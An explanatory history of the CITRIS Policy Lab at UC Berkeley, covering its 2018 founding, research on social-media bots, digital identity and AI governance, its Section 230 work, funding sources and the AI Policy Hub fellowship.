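# The CITRIS Policy Lab at UC Berkeley: founding, mission and history

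## CITRIS and the founding of the Policy Lab in 2018

CITRIS Tech Policy is a technology policy program at the University of California, based in Berkeley. From its launch in fall 2018 until 2025, it was called the CITRIS Policy Lab. Its researchers study subjects such as data privacy, social media and responsible artificial intelligence, and they advise policymakers in government and business. CITRIS, the institute that runs the program, says the program's purpose is to support research, education and "thought leadership" on the role of formal regulation (law and binding rules) and informal regulation (voluntary standards, company policies, professional norms). The California Policy Lab (2025), a nonpartisan research institute with sites at Berkeley and UCLA, is a separate organization.

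### The parent institute

CITRIS, the Center for Information Technology Research in the Interest of Society, is one of four Institutes for Science and Innovation that the University of California set up under Governor Gray Davis. The other three work on quantitative biology, telecommunications and nanosystems. Davis announced all four on December 4, 2000, according to an anniversary notice from CITRIS (2020). CITRIS usually gives 2001 as its year of creation, but some of its own pages give 2000, probably because of the December announcement. The institutes were meant to address large social problems and find new market applications for research. When Davis returned to speak in 2026, the institute's 25th year, he said he would ask of any invention, "does it benefit society? Does it make a difference?" (CITRIS, 2026).

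The Berkeley, Davis, Merced and Santa Cruz campuses share CITRIS. The institute works largely by supporting their existing professors with seed grants, staff, space and postdoctoral researchers. Between 2008 and 2020 it gave seed grants to 222 projects. In 2016 it became CITRIS and the Banatao Institute, in recognition of its early donors Dado and Maria Banatao. CITRIS credits Dado Banatao, a venture capitalist, with pioneering the chip set and graphics acceleration for personal computers.

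CITRIS placed its policy program among engineers, whereas universities tend to house technology policy in a law school or a school of public policy. Berkeley has programs in both. The institute also includes a nanofabrication cleanroom, a startup accelerator and a drone program. The lab depends on experts whose main posts are elsewhere. In a University of California profile of Brandie Nonnecke, the lab's first director, Karen Vo writes that the lab recruits experts across the four campuses to help draft bills and brief legislators. Nonnecke told Vo she thought the setting suited the work because tech policy issues require multiple disciplines and CITRIS was designed to combine them.

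That is a fair argument for involving engineers, but a law school can invite them too, and CITRIS has interests that a law school lacks. It helps launch startups, and its industry partners include Siemens and Microsoft. A policy program there is likely to focus first on how rules can help innovation, and the lab's mission statement includes "promoting innovation."

Some years before founding the Policy Lab, CITRIS hired Joe Simitian as its Director of Policy and Technology. Simitian had spent twelve years in the California legislature and had written the state's data breach notification law. CITRIS described his job as helping researchers work out how best to reach elected officials and their staff in Sacramento. Those researchers worked on other subjects, whereas the lab would study policy itself.

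### The Data and Democracy Initiative

The Policy Lab followed two earlier CITRIS programs. According to CITRIS's *Legacy Initiatives*, the Data and Democracy Initiative ran from 2011 to 2015 and then evolved into Connected Communities, which lasted until 2018. The Policy Lab took over Connected Communities' work on technology governance.

Both programs mostly built software and did little that looks like policy research. The first leaders of Data and Democracy were Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley engineering professor who works on robotics; Greg Niemeyer, a Berkeley artist; and Warren Sack, a software designer and media theorist at Santa Cruz. According to UC Santa Cruz's *UCSC professor investigates social impact of technology* (2011), their early projects included Metavid, a video archive of Congress whose users could correct the transcripts, and a site where scientists could review the expert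 testimony given to President Obama's science advisers. Sack's idea, which he admitted was "a terrible business model," was to build a better version of a government website, give it away and move on.

Gordy Slack's *Data and Democracy* described two more tools. Rashomon synchronized many phone videos of one protest so that a viewer could watch the same moment from several angles. Politify used a voter's income and zip code to estimate what each candidate's platform would cost that voter in taxes. The reason Niemeyer gave Slack for this work comes closer to the later lab's concerns. He said that "data is fast, policy is slow," and thought that better tools could narrow the gap.

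Camille Crittenden, who now directs CITRIS Tech Policy, joined in May 2012 to run the initiative alongside Goldberg, its faculty director. She came from the Human Rights Center at Berkeley's law school, where she had helped develop a program on human rights and technology. A year later she became deputy director of CITRIS as a whole, and CITRIS announced that she would continue running the initiative.

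### The California Report Card

The California Report Card matters more to the lab's history than the other projects because Crittenden, Goldberg and Nonnecke all worked on it. It was a website, made mainly for phones, where residents could grade their state. The initiative developed it with the office of Gavin Newsom, then lieutenant governor, and it launched on January 28, 2014.

A visitor first gave California a letter grade, from A+ to F, on six issues:

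- the rollout of the Affordable Care Act
- public schools
- the cost of state colleges and universities
- access to state services for undocumented immigrants
- marijuana laws
- marriage rights for same-sex partners

After each grade, the site showed the median of everyone's grades so far. The visitor then entered an online "café" to suggest issues for the next report card and to grade other people's suggestions, once for how important the issue was and once for how well the state was handling it. Each suggestion appeared as a coffee mug. The software placed the mugs by principal component analysis, a statistical method that compresses several scores into a few coordinates, so mugs close together came from people who had graded the six issues alike. The team chose a map over a list because people in an earlier Berkeley study had explored more divergent ideas when they saw them on a map.

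The team published its results in Civic Media Project's *The California Report Card Version 1.0*. Between January and June 2014, more than 9,000 residents from all 58 counties gave over 23,000 grades and suggested over 300 issues. People who choose to visit such a site may differ from other Californians, so the team also asked 611 people the same questions in a randomized reference survey. Average grades in the two groups differed by 3%, which is decent evidence that the grades were not badly skewed. But the comparison covers only the six preset issues, so it doesn't show whether the suggestions in the café were representative.

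The project's main political result came out of the café. Many participants wanted the state to do more to prepare for disasters, and on March 20 Newsom announced that he would make disaster preparedness a top priority. Government Technology's *California Report Card Already Leads to Action* quotes him as saying, "I didn't see that coming at all." His surprise may well have been real, but he had a stake in the project. His office had helped build the platform, and CITRIS's launch announcement, *How do you grade California?*, had already scheduled a public forum for March 20 where he and Goldberg would discuss the results. The episode shows that a politician who had put his name to the tool was willing to answer the people who used it. Neither the team nor Government Technology reported a change in state policy.

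### Nonnecke's route to the lab

Nonnecke began in graphic design. As a student at Iowa State University, she built a website for a rural development center that worked in the Kamuli District of Uganda. She noticed that most people there owned cell phones, even though most had no easy access to electricity and walked a long way for clean water. According to Vo, this drew her to telecommunications policy, the emphasis of the doctorate she finished at Pennsylvania State University in 2013. She then came to Berkeley as a postdoctoral researcher with Crittenden and Goldberg and managed research and development for Data and Democracy.

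Working on the Report Card changed her interests. She told Vo that she had not realized at the time that "we were building a recommender system", software that decides what to show each user, as Google and the social media platforms do. Once she saw how much such systems can influence people, she turned to how to govern them. Her remark is probably the clearest link on record between the civic apps of the early 2010s and a program on regulation, a connection that the institutional history alone does not explain.

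She also took the Report Card's method abroad, including to Uganda, where a version with infographics and audio instructions gathered opinions on reproductive health training. With Crittenden she launched Tech for Social Good, a CITRIS program that pays for student projects. Early projects included a flexible robot for disaster relief and a platform to connect refugees with services. According to a speaker's biography at Constellation Research, she directed the program while she was still research and development manager, before she led the Policy Lab.

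### From plan to program

In 2018 CITRIS began to rethink all of its programs. Faculty leaders and senior staff spent about a year on a strategic plan called Vision 2025. The institute's director, the Berkeley electrical engineer Costas Spanos, presented the plan as a response to fast changes in information technology, especially artificial intelligence. He told CITRIS that many people worry about what AI will do in the next two or three years, but not in the next ten or twenty.

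CITRIS started hiring before the plan was public. *Job Opportunities*, its list of vacancies, includes a director of development in July 2018, a director for the Women in Technology Initiative in August, and a director for the CITRIS Policy Lab on October 8.

The October 8 notice is the earliest item in CITRIS's policy news archive to name the lab, and the archive has no launch announcement. The "fall 2018" launch date that the institute has used ever since therefore can't be tied to a particular day, and October 8 is the best reference point. By then the lab had a name, and its top position was vacant. The next item in the archive, about a tsunami in Indonesia, lists the researcher Louise Comfort as one of the lab's affiliated scholars.

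Nonnecke got the job in late 2018, as her postdoctoral appointment ended. CITRIS introduced Vision 2025 at a town hall meeting in its Berkeley building on December 5 and formally launched the plan early in 2019. *Announcing new directors for expanded programs*, which CITRIS published around the same time, described Nonnecke as "founding director" of a lab "launched last fall". It also named five other people, including the political scientist John Zysman, who was to lead a new program on the future of work, and a new head for the startup accelerator.

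Under Vision 2025, the institute went from four main lines of research to six. Three of the older lines, on health, robotics and sustainable infrastructure, stayed and became "Core Technology". The Policy Lab joined the future of work and women in technology under a new heading, "Technology and Society". Connected Communities, which had closed in 2018, appears to have been the fourth of the old lines and to have been replaced by the lab, since the other three remained. The institute's seed grants, its main offering to professors, were now open to proposals in all six areas.

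### The director's job

CITRIS's advertisement, *Job Opportunity*, gives the most detailed account of what the institute wanted from the lab before anyone was running it. It divides the director's time as follows:

| Share of time | Duty |
|---|---|
| 30% | Run the Policy Lab and Tech for Social Good |
| 20% | Help develop research, take part in conferences, handle public relations |
| 10% | Find funding and other revenue |
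| 10% | Manage money and staff |
| 10% | Assess how well the program works and recommend changes |
| 7.5% | Bring researchers from different programs and departments together |
| 7.5% | Take part in budgeting and accounting |
| 5% | Sit on committees and help with planning |

Money and staffing made up 27.5% of the director's job. Research, conferences and publicity together made up 20%, and the director only "assists" with research. A principal investigator, the senior academic responsible for a research program, was to direct the work of setting the lab's agenda, funding and objectives. Applicants needed a background in policy research and "highly skilled fundraising experience", while an advanced degree was preferred but not required. These duties and requirements suggest that CITRIS was looking more for a manager who knew the field and could raise money than for a scholar with her own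 research program.

The percentages in the notice were a plan made before the lab had a director, so they don't show how Nonnecke spent her time. Large universities write such notices to fit standard job grades, and some of the wording (the director "oversees a moderately sized academic or research program") could describe almost any center on campus. In practice, the director seems to have had more say than the notice described. According to the CITRIS Policy Lab's *About*, the lab's director and the deputy director of CITRIS guided the research agenda together, in consultation with two advisory boards.

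According to the notice, whoever took the post would run both the lab and Tech for Social Good, which Nonnecke had helped to start and was already directing, so she was an obvious candidate.

### Who founded the lab

Published accounts differ on who founded the CITRIS Policy Lab. Tech Policy Press's short contributor biography, *Brandie Nonnecke*, says that Nonnecke "founded the CITRIS Policy Lab" and names no other founder. CITRIS has generally named both Nonnecke and Camille Crittenden. Its 2019 slides, *Leading the new information technology landscape*, list Nonnecke as founding director and Crittenden as co-founder. The lab's staff page, as published by CITRIS while Nonnecke was in charge, listed her as "Co-Founder and Director" and Crittenden as "Co-Founder". CITRIS's current biography of Crittenden, *Camille Crittenden*, also describes her as a co-founder.

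The version with two founders has better support. "Founding director" means only that Nonnecke was the first to hold the post, so it doesn't conflict with Crittenden's title. The staff page is particularly good evidence because Nonnecke led the lab at the time and could presumably have had it changed. The order of events also supports the joint title. CITRIS advertised for a director in October 2018, before it had appointed Nonnecke, so its leaders had already decided to create the lab. Crittenden was then the institute's deputy director and had run the initiative that the lab grew out of. It is unclear who first proposed the lab, and all the evidence for the joint title comes from CITRIS itself.

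## The lab's mission, research areas and published work

The CITRIS Policy Lab's mission statement lists three activities, which are research, education and "thought leadership". Research and education are ordinary university work. "Thought leadership" is a looser term, common in business, for trying to influence how other people think about a subject. The lab has done this through op-eds, briefings and comments to journalists.

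The rest of the statement is about how regulation can promote innovation and increase its benefits to society. This is reasonable to study because a privacy law can make people more willing to use a digital service, and a technical standard can let different companies' products work together. But the statement doesn't mention harm, so a reader can't tell what the lab would recommend if a rule protected people but also slowed a technology down. The lab's vision statement doesn't settle this either. It describes a world where timely research informs decisions about technology, but a government could consider that research and still approve or ban almost any technology.

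The lab uses warmer language in *Broader Impact Support*, a page that offers help to researchers. It describes the lab's work as "in the interest of society", a phrase from the institute's name. In 2019 Nonnecke told CITRIS that policymakers wanted to understand how technology could "benefit society" and how to make harm less likely. But "society" includes people who want different rules, such as a platform's users, its shareholders and the people its users harass. None of these descriptions ranks their interests or specifies when regulation should hold a technology back. The lab's published work is a better guide to both questions.

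### The seven research areas

CITRIS lists seven research areas for the program. CITRIS also keeps a list of its reports and publications, with 19 items. Seven of them appeared before the lab existed and one after the renaming, which leaves 11 from the lab's own years. This is how the list matches the areas:

| Research area | Work from the lab's years | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Computational propaganda (automated propaganda and harassment on social media) | Study of Twitter bots, 2019 | None |
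| Responsible AI | Paper on AI and economic development in Nigeria, 2021 | Report on AI and inclusion in cities, 2017 |
| Digital inclusion (fair access to broadband and other technology) | Conference paper on measuring digital inclusion in Mexico, 2019 | None |
| Democratic innovations (digital tools for public participation) | None | Three papers on participation platforms, 2015–2017, one of them on the California Report Card |
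| Blockchain | Report on identity and health records for homeless Californians, 2020 | None |
| Health | Report on privacy and COVID-19 surveillance, 2020 | Paper on telehealth, 2016 |
| Environment | Report on wildfires and health, 2019 | Report on connected devices and sustainability, 2016 |

By this count, the lab published little in any area and nothing in democratic innovations. It appears to have inherited that area from the Data and Democracy Initiative, which built tools in that area. The health report also fits its area poorly, because CITRIS defines the area as improving care through technology, whereas the report is about the privacy risks of tracking a disease.

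The other five items from the lab's years don't clearly fit in the table. One is a study of digital identity systems. The rest are about online platforms: a legal brief, articles on TikTok and on platform design, and a report on researchers' access to data under the European Union's Digital Services Act. CITRIS lists data privacy and platform governance among the program's topics, but neither has its own research area.

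However, the list omits a journal article by Nonnecke and others on bots in the 2018 immigration debate, a report on public sector work that Microsoft supported, and most of the lab's work on AI governance. With those included, responsible AI is clearly the strongest area and computational propaganda is probably second. There is still very little work on blockchain, health and the environment.

### Bots in the abortion debate

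*Women's Reproductive Rights*, by Nonnecke, Martin del Campo and colleagues, examines how automated Twitter accounts took part in the American debate over abortion. The Institute for the Future, a nonprofit in Palo Alto, published the study in 2019 as part of a series on propaganda before the 2018 midterm elections. The team collected over 1.7 million tweets from 463,261 accounts between August 27 and September 7, 2018, a period that included the first Senate hearing on Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court.

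The team mapped which accounts mentioned which others, then calculated each account's betweenness centrality, a measure of how often it lies on the shortest path between two other accounts. Accounts with high scores can pass messages between parts of the network that otherwise have little contact. The team ran 836 such accounts through Botometer, an Indiana University program that uses more than 1,000 features of an account to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely it is to be automated. They classed the 137 accounts that scored 0.6 or higher as bots.

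Finally, 16 coders, trained at Berkeley's Human Rights Center, read all 872 tweets from the ten most central bots, five on each side of the debate. Two people coded each tweet, and they agreed almost perfectly. They marked 103 tweets as harassing, 181 as politically divisive and one as hate speech. Adding up the figures for each account gives this comparison:

| | Tweets | Harassing | Divisive |
|---|---|---|---|
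| Five pro-choice bots | 727 | 48 (6.6%) | 142 (19.5%) |
| Five pro-life bots | 145 | 55 (37.9%) | 39 (26.9%) |

Nonnecke and colleagues concluded that pro-life bots were more likely to harass and pro-choice bots more likely to spread divisiveness. Their data support the conclusion about harassment but not the one about divisiveness. The pro-choice bots sent more divisive tweets only because they sent five times as many tweets, and any given tweet from a pro-life bot was more likely to be divisive. There were five accounts on each side, and one account sent just seven tweets, so I wouldn't generalize from either percentage.

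The team also traced two false stories. More than a dozen bots posted a misleadingly cut quotation to suggest that Margaret Sanger, the founder of Planned Parenthood, had wanted to "exterminate" Black Americans, and other accounts retweeted it thousands of times. Bots also repeated the claim that Planned Parenthood sells fetal tissue for profit. The team called its results preliminary and warned that Botometer can misclassify both people and bots. They didn't code tweets from human accounts, so they couldn't tell whether the bots behaved worse than people.

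### Digital identity in four countries

In the second study of 2019, *Responsible Digital ID*, Nonnecke, Ruhrmann and Sampson Geroski (2019) examined how national digital identity systems affect civil and political rights. They chose Argentina, Estonia, Kenya and China for their regional influence and differing political systems, though a shortage of public information also limited the choice. They assessed each country on data protection, political participation and the inclusion of ethnic minorities, using five criteria for each topic. The criteria include whether police need a judge's permission to see the data and whether people can opt out without losing services.

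Estonia came out best. Its ID card gives access to voting, taxes and health care, and nearly everyone uses it. The state encrypts and tracks data as it moves between agencies, and keeps a backup in Luxembourg. But in 2017 a flaw in the cards' chips led the government to suspend online services for almost 750,000 cardholders. The paper also calls enrollment "essentially mandatory" for taking part in Estonia's digital economy.

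Argentina's system is voluntary and checks users' faces against a federal biometric database. Its weak point is that police can search that database without requesting access and that a privacy law from 2000 has broad exceptions for the state.

Kenya's government began registering people without consulting the public. The Nubian Rights Forum and two human rights commissions sued, and in April 2019 the High Court temporarily barred the government from collecting DNA and GPS coordinates or making registration compulsory. Three months later, a new bill proposed to make registration a condition of many public services.

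The paper identifies few effective safeguards in China, where the state links ID numbers to surveillance cameras, online activity and other records. A leaked facial recognition database covered more than 2.5 million people in Xinjiang, the home region of the Uighur minority.

The comparison is uneven because the authors define digital identity broadly enough to include surveillance cameras, so the Chinese case is mostly about policing while the Estonian one is mostly about public services. But the study is much clearer than the mission statement about when rules should restrain a technology. Nonnecke and colleagues recommend binding privacy standards, independent audits and limits on using the data to track political behavior, and want governments to put data protections in place before launching a system.

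### Briefings and the legislation database

In late February 2019, a few months after Nonnecke became director, she and Costas Spanos spent two days in Washington. President Trump had just signed an executive order on AI, and they presented a briefing called "Harnessing the Power of AI" to nearly 50 congressional staff members. Nonnecke told CITRIS that they had also called on Congress to keep funding research that combines AI with the social sciences and humanities. Universities would benefit from that funding, so the visit also served the institute's interests. CITRIS reported good conversations but no resulting decision.

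CITRIS also announced a briefing at the State Capitol in Sacramento for April 1, 2019, with Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The announcement dates from March, so it shows only what was planned.

In 2020 the lab launched a public database of federal and California bills on AI. According to CITRIS, it opened with 77 records, each listing a bill's summary, sponsors and their party, and status, and the lab promised monthly updates. The lab later helped launch a similar database of federal bills to change Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from many lawsuits. A larger database seems to have replaced the AI one. CITRIS Policy Lab's *Federal & State AI Legislation* now directs visitors to a tracker with more than 1,000 bills, built at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible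 AI.

Other claims of influence are harder to assess. Vo, for example, doesn't name any bill that the lab's experts helped to draft. In October 2022 CITRIS reported that the White House had acknowledged the lab in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The acknowledgment suggests that the lab had contact with the drafters, but not that it changed the text. Nonnecke gave feedback to the drafters of a federal executive order on AI in November 2023, after the White House had released the order.

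### The university's rules on AI

The best evidence that the lab's work led to change comes from the University of California itself. In August 2020, the university set up a Presidential Working Group on AI with 32 faculty and staff from all ten campuses. Nonnecke co-chaired it with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the university's chief compliance officer, Alexander Bustamante. Crittenden co-chaired the subcommittee on student experience. The group studied the use of AI in the university's own services, but not in academic research.

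The UC Presidential Working Group on AI's *Recommendations to Guide the University of California's Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2021) credits Nonnecke with leading the writing and design. The group interviewed dozens of people and surveyed the campuses' technology chiefs, who worried most about bias and discrimination. Since the university buys most of its AI tools from outside companies, the group concentrated on the point of purchase. It made four recommendations:

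- build eight principles for responsible AI into purchasing and oversight
- set up councils on each campus and coordinate them across the university
- assess each tool's risks before buying it and for as long as it is in use
- list the tools in a public database

The first of the eight principles, "appropriateness", calls for weighing benefits, risks and the needs of the people affected to decide whether the university should use AI for a task or prohibit it. The lab's mission statement does not include this restraint.

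President Michael Drake adopted the principles and recommendations on October 6, 2021, according to the University of California. CITRIS's *UC adopts recommendations for the responsible use of artificial intelligence* gives October 18, which may be the date of the public announcement. In May 2022 Drake created a standing AI Council to help carry them out, and Nonnecke joined it. The university documents these changes in how it governs AI, but they don't show that any campus rejected a harmful tool or treated anyone more fairly as a result. In 2020 Karen Altridge of the university's newsroom wrote that the guidelines could influence business and governments worldwide, but that was a hope expressed before the group had finished its work.

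### Guidance on the risks of large AI models

Nonnecke also co-wrote *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), which is guidance for companies that build large AI models. It provides practices for identifying, analyzing and reducing the risks of models that can perform many different tasks. It is meant to be used with the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency.

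The guidance is not binding, and its publication is not evidence that any developer followed it. *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, published in Tech Policy Press, called on governments to go further by setting mandatory standards and giving regulators enough authority and money to enforce them. In the lab's terms, this would turn informal regulation into formal regulation.

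CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* gives the lab a prominent place in this work, but it connects only one of the eight authors, Nonnecke, with the lab. It describes the other seven as her colleagues at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, which published the guidance. The title is fair in saying that the lab helped, but most of the credit belongs to the center.

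### What counts as the lab's work

The publications list has the same problem of credit. Its two oldest reports, on connected devices (2016) and AI in cities (2017), can't be the lab's work because they came out before CITRIS created it. They are probably listed because Nonnecke and Crittenden co-wrote both. They are better read as the founders' earlier research at CITRIS.

It is less clear whether the 2019 wildfire report is the lab's own work. Its main author, Bruce Riordan, worked at the California Institute for Energy and Environment, another University of California institute. He thanked the lab for designing the report and helping him write a blog post about it, but he doesn't credit it with the findings. Governor Newsom's Forest Management Task Force later invited him to present. The lab helped the research reach officials, which is part of its mission.

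The hardest work to attribute is a brief to the US Supreme Court in *Gonzalez v. Google*, filed in January 2023. CITRIS includes it among the program's reports and names six authors. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2023), a nonprofit that advocates for free expression and privacy online, submitted the brief with those six technologists, and the nonprofit's lawyers signed it. Nonnecke's title appears "for identification purposes only", a standard way to make clear that a person's employer has not taken a position. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Brief of Center for Democracy and Technology and 6 Technologies* (2023) likewise presents the brief through the center's own researcher, Jonathan Stray. CITRIS can fairly publicize the brief as Nonnecke's work, but the brief doesn't commit the lab to a view.

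### Section 230 and platform design

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. In *Gonzalez*, the family of an American student killed in an ISIS attack sued Google, claiming that YouTube had recommended ISIS videos to its users. The question was whether Section 230 protects recommendations as well as the videos.

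Nonnecke and the other signers argued that Section 230 protects recommendations. Any service with more content than it can display has to choose what to show and in what order, and they saw no technical difference between doing that and recommending. They expected that services would remove too much if they could be sued over their rankings. A restaurant review site, for instance, might take down a harsh review to avoid a defamation suit but would have no reason to remove a kind one. The Court decided the case in May 2023 without ruling on Section 230.

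Two months before that decision, Nonnecke and Hany Farid, a Berkeley computer scientist, published "The Case for Regulating Platform Design" in *Wired*. Farid had supported the other side in *Gonzalez*, and the brief Nonnecke signed disputes his claim that platforms can reliably detect dangerous content. According to a release from the Counter Extremism Project, which Farid advises, the two wrote that YouTube's recommendation features "materially contribute to harm because they prioritize outrageous and sensational material". They wanted courts to set aside arguments about content and treat such features as negligently designed products.

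The two positions overlap considerably. The signers of the brief accepted that platforms can do harm and that other laws can apply to them. They also noted that Section 230 doesn't protect a company that helps develop the unlawful content. And one of the precedents that Farid and Nonnecke favored, *Lemmon v. Snap*, is consistent with the brief. The case concerned a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving, a danger that didn't depend on what anyone else had posted.

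Making YouTube's recommendations less sensational, by contrast, means ranking some people's videos lower, and the brief treats ranking as publishing. The article and the brief therefore support opposite conclusions about ranking. A company that feared negligence suits over its rankings would also have the same reason to remove too much. Farid and Nonnecke's objection that YouTube pays people to make harmful videos is stronger, because paying for content comes closer to helping develop it.

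## Staff, advisers, funding and partner programs

Most people who held a title at the CITRIS Policy Lab did not work there. *People*, the lab's staff page from Nonnecke's time as director, lists 26 current names. Only the two co-founders, Nonnecke and Crittenden, are listed under "Leadership", and Crittenden's main job was helping to run CITRIS as a whole. The other 24 were advisers, affiliated scholars or visitors.

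### Advisers and scholars

The director consulted a Faculty Advisory Board on the research agenda. It had 11 professors: seven from Berkeley, two from Davis, and one each from Merced and Santa Cruz. Three taught in engineering or computer science and four in law schools, which gave the lab legal expertise that was scarce in its parent institute.

Hany Farid, the computer scientist who wrote about platform design with Nonnecke, was probably the most active member. He was also Senior Faculty Advisor, helped lead one of the lab's joint programs and was the first guest on its video series. Jennifer Granholm, a former governor of Michigan, taught law and public policy at Berkeley. When President-elect Biden nominated her as Secretary of Energy in December 2020, CITRIS noted that she was on the lab's board. Laura Tyson was a former dean of Berkeley's business school. There is no public sign of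 what Granholm or Tyson contributed to the lab's research.

The lab also said that its director consulted an external board, but its staff page lists no board members, so it's unclear whether anyone served on it. CITRIS's *Meet Our Team*, from 2024, lists an advisory board for the whole institute that includes outsiders, among them several investors, a Siemens research executive and the head of California's technology department.

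The 12 affiliated scholars included a civil engineer at Berkeley, a journalism professor in Texas and the chief executive of POPVOX, a civic technology company. They seem to have had no fixed duties as affiliates. David Evan Harris, who taught at Berkeley as a Chancellor's Public Scholar, was the most visible in the press. CITRIS publicized his comments in *The Guardian* on AI falling into the wrong hands and his calls for caution about open-source AI models, presenting them as the work of an affiliate. This brought the lab attention, but there is no evidence that it funded or contributed to his work.

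Brian Christian, the lab's visiting scholar, wrote *The Alignment Problem*, a book about getting AI systems to follow human values. CITRIS promoted the book but didn't describe any research he did for the lab. An earlier visitor, Alejandro Martin del Campo of the Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico, did research there, co-writing the study of bots in the abortion debate.

The public record doesn't show how many people the lab paid. CITRIS's 2024 staff list links only Nonnecke to the lab, and seven people to CITRIS Health. The lab could also use the institute's shared staff. For example, Dan Chapman, a senior artist at CITRIS, was the production designer of the lab's video series. The lab's blog lists Henriette Ruhrmann, who co-wrote the digital identity study, as a researcher there in 2019, but doesn't show whether she was paid. My best guess is that the lab had one salaried director, with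 temporary help from students and junior researchers. By 2023 the director, Nonnecke, also held posts at Berkeley's public policy school and its law school.

### Funding

The lab's budget is not public. CITRIS advertised the director's job and presumably paid at least part of the salary. The job included fundraising, so CITRIS evidently didn't plan to cover all of the lab's costs itself.

*The Future of Public Sector Work*, a 2020 report by the lab, says that Microsoft supported it but gives no amount. The report examined AI and other new tools in schools, social services and law enforcement. Microsoft sells software to governments, so it had a commercial interest in the subject. In October 2020 the lab also published an interview with Scott Mauvais, a director at Microsoft Philanthropies, about the tech industry's role in public sector work.

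Parts of CITRIS's *The Risks and Rewards of Emerging Technologies within Public Services*, an article promoting the report, read like a case for buying more technology. It describes public computer systems as "in dire need of being updated" and new tools as "ready to be put into service". But the recommendations would make those tools harder to sell. The lab wanted agencies to review the tools often, train workers to evaluate them, and change purchasing rules so that efficiency didn't outweigh fairness to the public. I don't think a company that cared only about sales would have asked for this. Still, the recommendations are mostly about how agencies should adopt new tools rather than whether they should, and the first question is easier for a vendor.

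The lab disclosed Microsoft's support in both places, so readers could take it into account. It didn't say whether Microsoft chose the three sectors or saw a draft, and no safeguard other than this disclosure is public.

The largest known sum came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and funded the AI Policy Hub, the lab's fellowship program with Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. The institute's grant record *University of California at Berkeley*, dated July 5, 2023, gives no amount. A second record with the same title and description, published on October 19, lists a recommended amount of $600,000.

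These are probably two separate grants. The 2023 dates are when the institute published the records, not necessarily when it awarded the money. Future of Life Institute's *2022 Grants* lists the Hub among that year's awards, and CITRIS also dates the support to 2022, so the July record probably describes the 2022 grant and the $600,000 was a later one. But the two descriptions are identical, so the institute may have posted one grant twice. The lab's share is also unknown, because Berkeley was the named recipient and the Hub had two hosts.

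The Future of Life Institute also has views about AI. Its other 2022 grants included one to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so it might have wanted the Hub to concentrate on catastrophic risks. It probably didn't insist on this, since the fellows' subjects in the last year included AI in social services and ways to involve the public in AI development. It is harder to tell whether the institute affected which students the Hub chose.

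### The AI Policy Hub

CITRIS announced the Hub in March 2022. It was meant to train Berkeley graduate students to turn their research into proposals for governing AI. The lab ran it jointly with the AI Security Initiative, a research group at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. The center dates from 2015 and the initiative from 2019, according to UC Berkeley's job advertisement *Program Director, AI Security Initiative (5219C)*. The Hub's co-directors were Nonnecke, from the lab, and Jessica Newman, from the initiative. Newman directed the initiative, according to *Jessica Newman*, a biography from CNAS, a Washington think tank. She was also one of the lab's affiliated scholars.

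The Hub took six fellows a year. CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub announces its inaugural cohort* names five doctoral students and one master's student, who started in fall 2022. Nonnecke said they represented "a diversity of backgrounds and disciplinary expertise", but the next cohort came from a much narrower range of fields. *AI Policy Hub welcomes second cohort of graduate fellows* lists six fellows, five of them doctoral students in electrical engineering and computer sciences. The 2024–25 cohort was more varied. *AI Policy Hub welcomes new class of fellows* lists three students from that department and one each from law, public policy and social welfare. CITRIS named the fellows each year but didn't explain how the Hub had chosen them.

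Faculty and staff mentored the fellows, who also attended training sessions, received introductions to policymakers and presented their work at a public symposium each spring. CITRIS called them "graduate student researchers", the University of California's title for a paid research job, so they were probably paid, though the amount isn't public.

Two projects from the final year, both listed in CITRIS Policy Lab's *AI Policy Hub*, give an idea of the range. Syomantak Chaudhuri, an engineering student, worked on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what a result computed from many people's data can reveal about any one of them. In its basic form, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, which software usually achieves by adding random noise. Standard systems set one ε for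 everyone. Chaudhuri studied how to let people choose their own level of privacy without making the resulting AI model unreliable, which is difficult because people who ask for more privacy provide less usable information.

Audrey Mitchell, a law student, studied safeguards for the use of AI in legal proceedings. Courts need this work because lawyers have already filed briefs citing nonexistent cases generated by chatbots.

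According to CITRIS, the Hub had three cohorts, 18 fellows and 11 faculty advisers. The number of fellows matches the yearly announcements. CITRIS's *Celebrating scholarship from the AI Policy Hub* also credits the fellows with helping "to embed technical defense into national policy", but it names no fellow or policy, so the claim cannot be assessed as it stands.

The fellowship has almost certainly ended. In that tribute, published in March 2026, CITRIS wrote about the cohorts in the past tense. *Policy*, CITRIS's policy news, mentions no cohort after 2024–25 in its coverage through October 2026. When the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity advertised for a new director of the AI Security Initiative in 2026, it did not list the Hub among the duties. Neither host appears to have announced a closure, so the reason is unclear. Nonnecke's departure in 2025 and the end of the grant money may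 have contributed.

### Other joint programs

The lab added six other programs and events between 2020 and 2024, and it shared all of them.

| Program | Start | Partners | Who led it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights by Design fellowships | 2020 | Taraaz, a human rights organization | The lab and Taraaz |
| Our Better Web | April 2022 | Several Berkeley schools | Nonnecke, with a group of deans and professors |
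| Artificial Intelligence, Platforms, and Society Project | January 2023 | Berkeley Center for Law and Technology | Nonnecke, through her post at the law center, and a law professor |
| Tech policy fellows | March 2023 | Goldman School of Public Policy; later also the School of Information | Nonnecke, through the Goldman School and the lab |
| TecHype | September 2023 | Goldman School | The lab, with the Goldman School as co-producer |
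| Tech Policy Summit | March 2024 | Goldman School and School of Information | The three hosts |

Sharing programs let a very small lab do much more than it could have done alone. It also makes the lab's contribution hard to separate from its partners', especially where Nonnecke worked for both.

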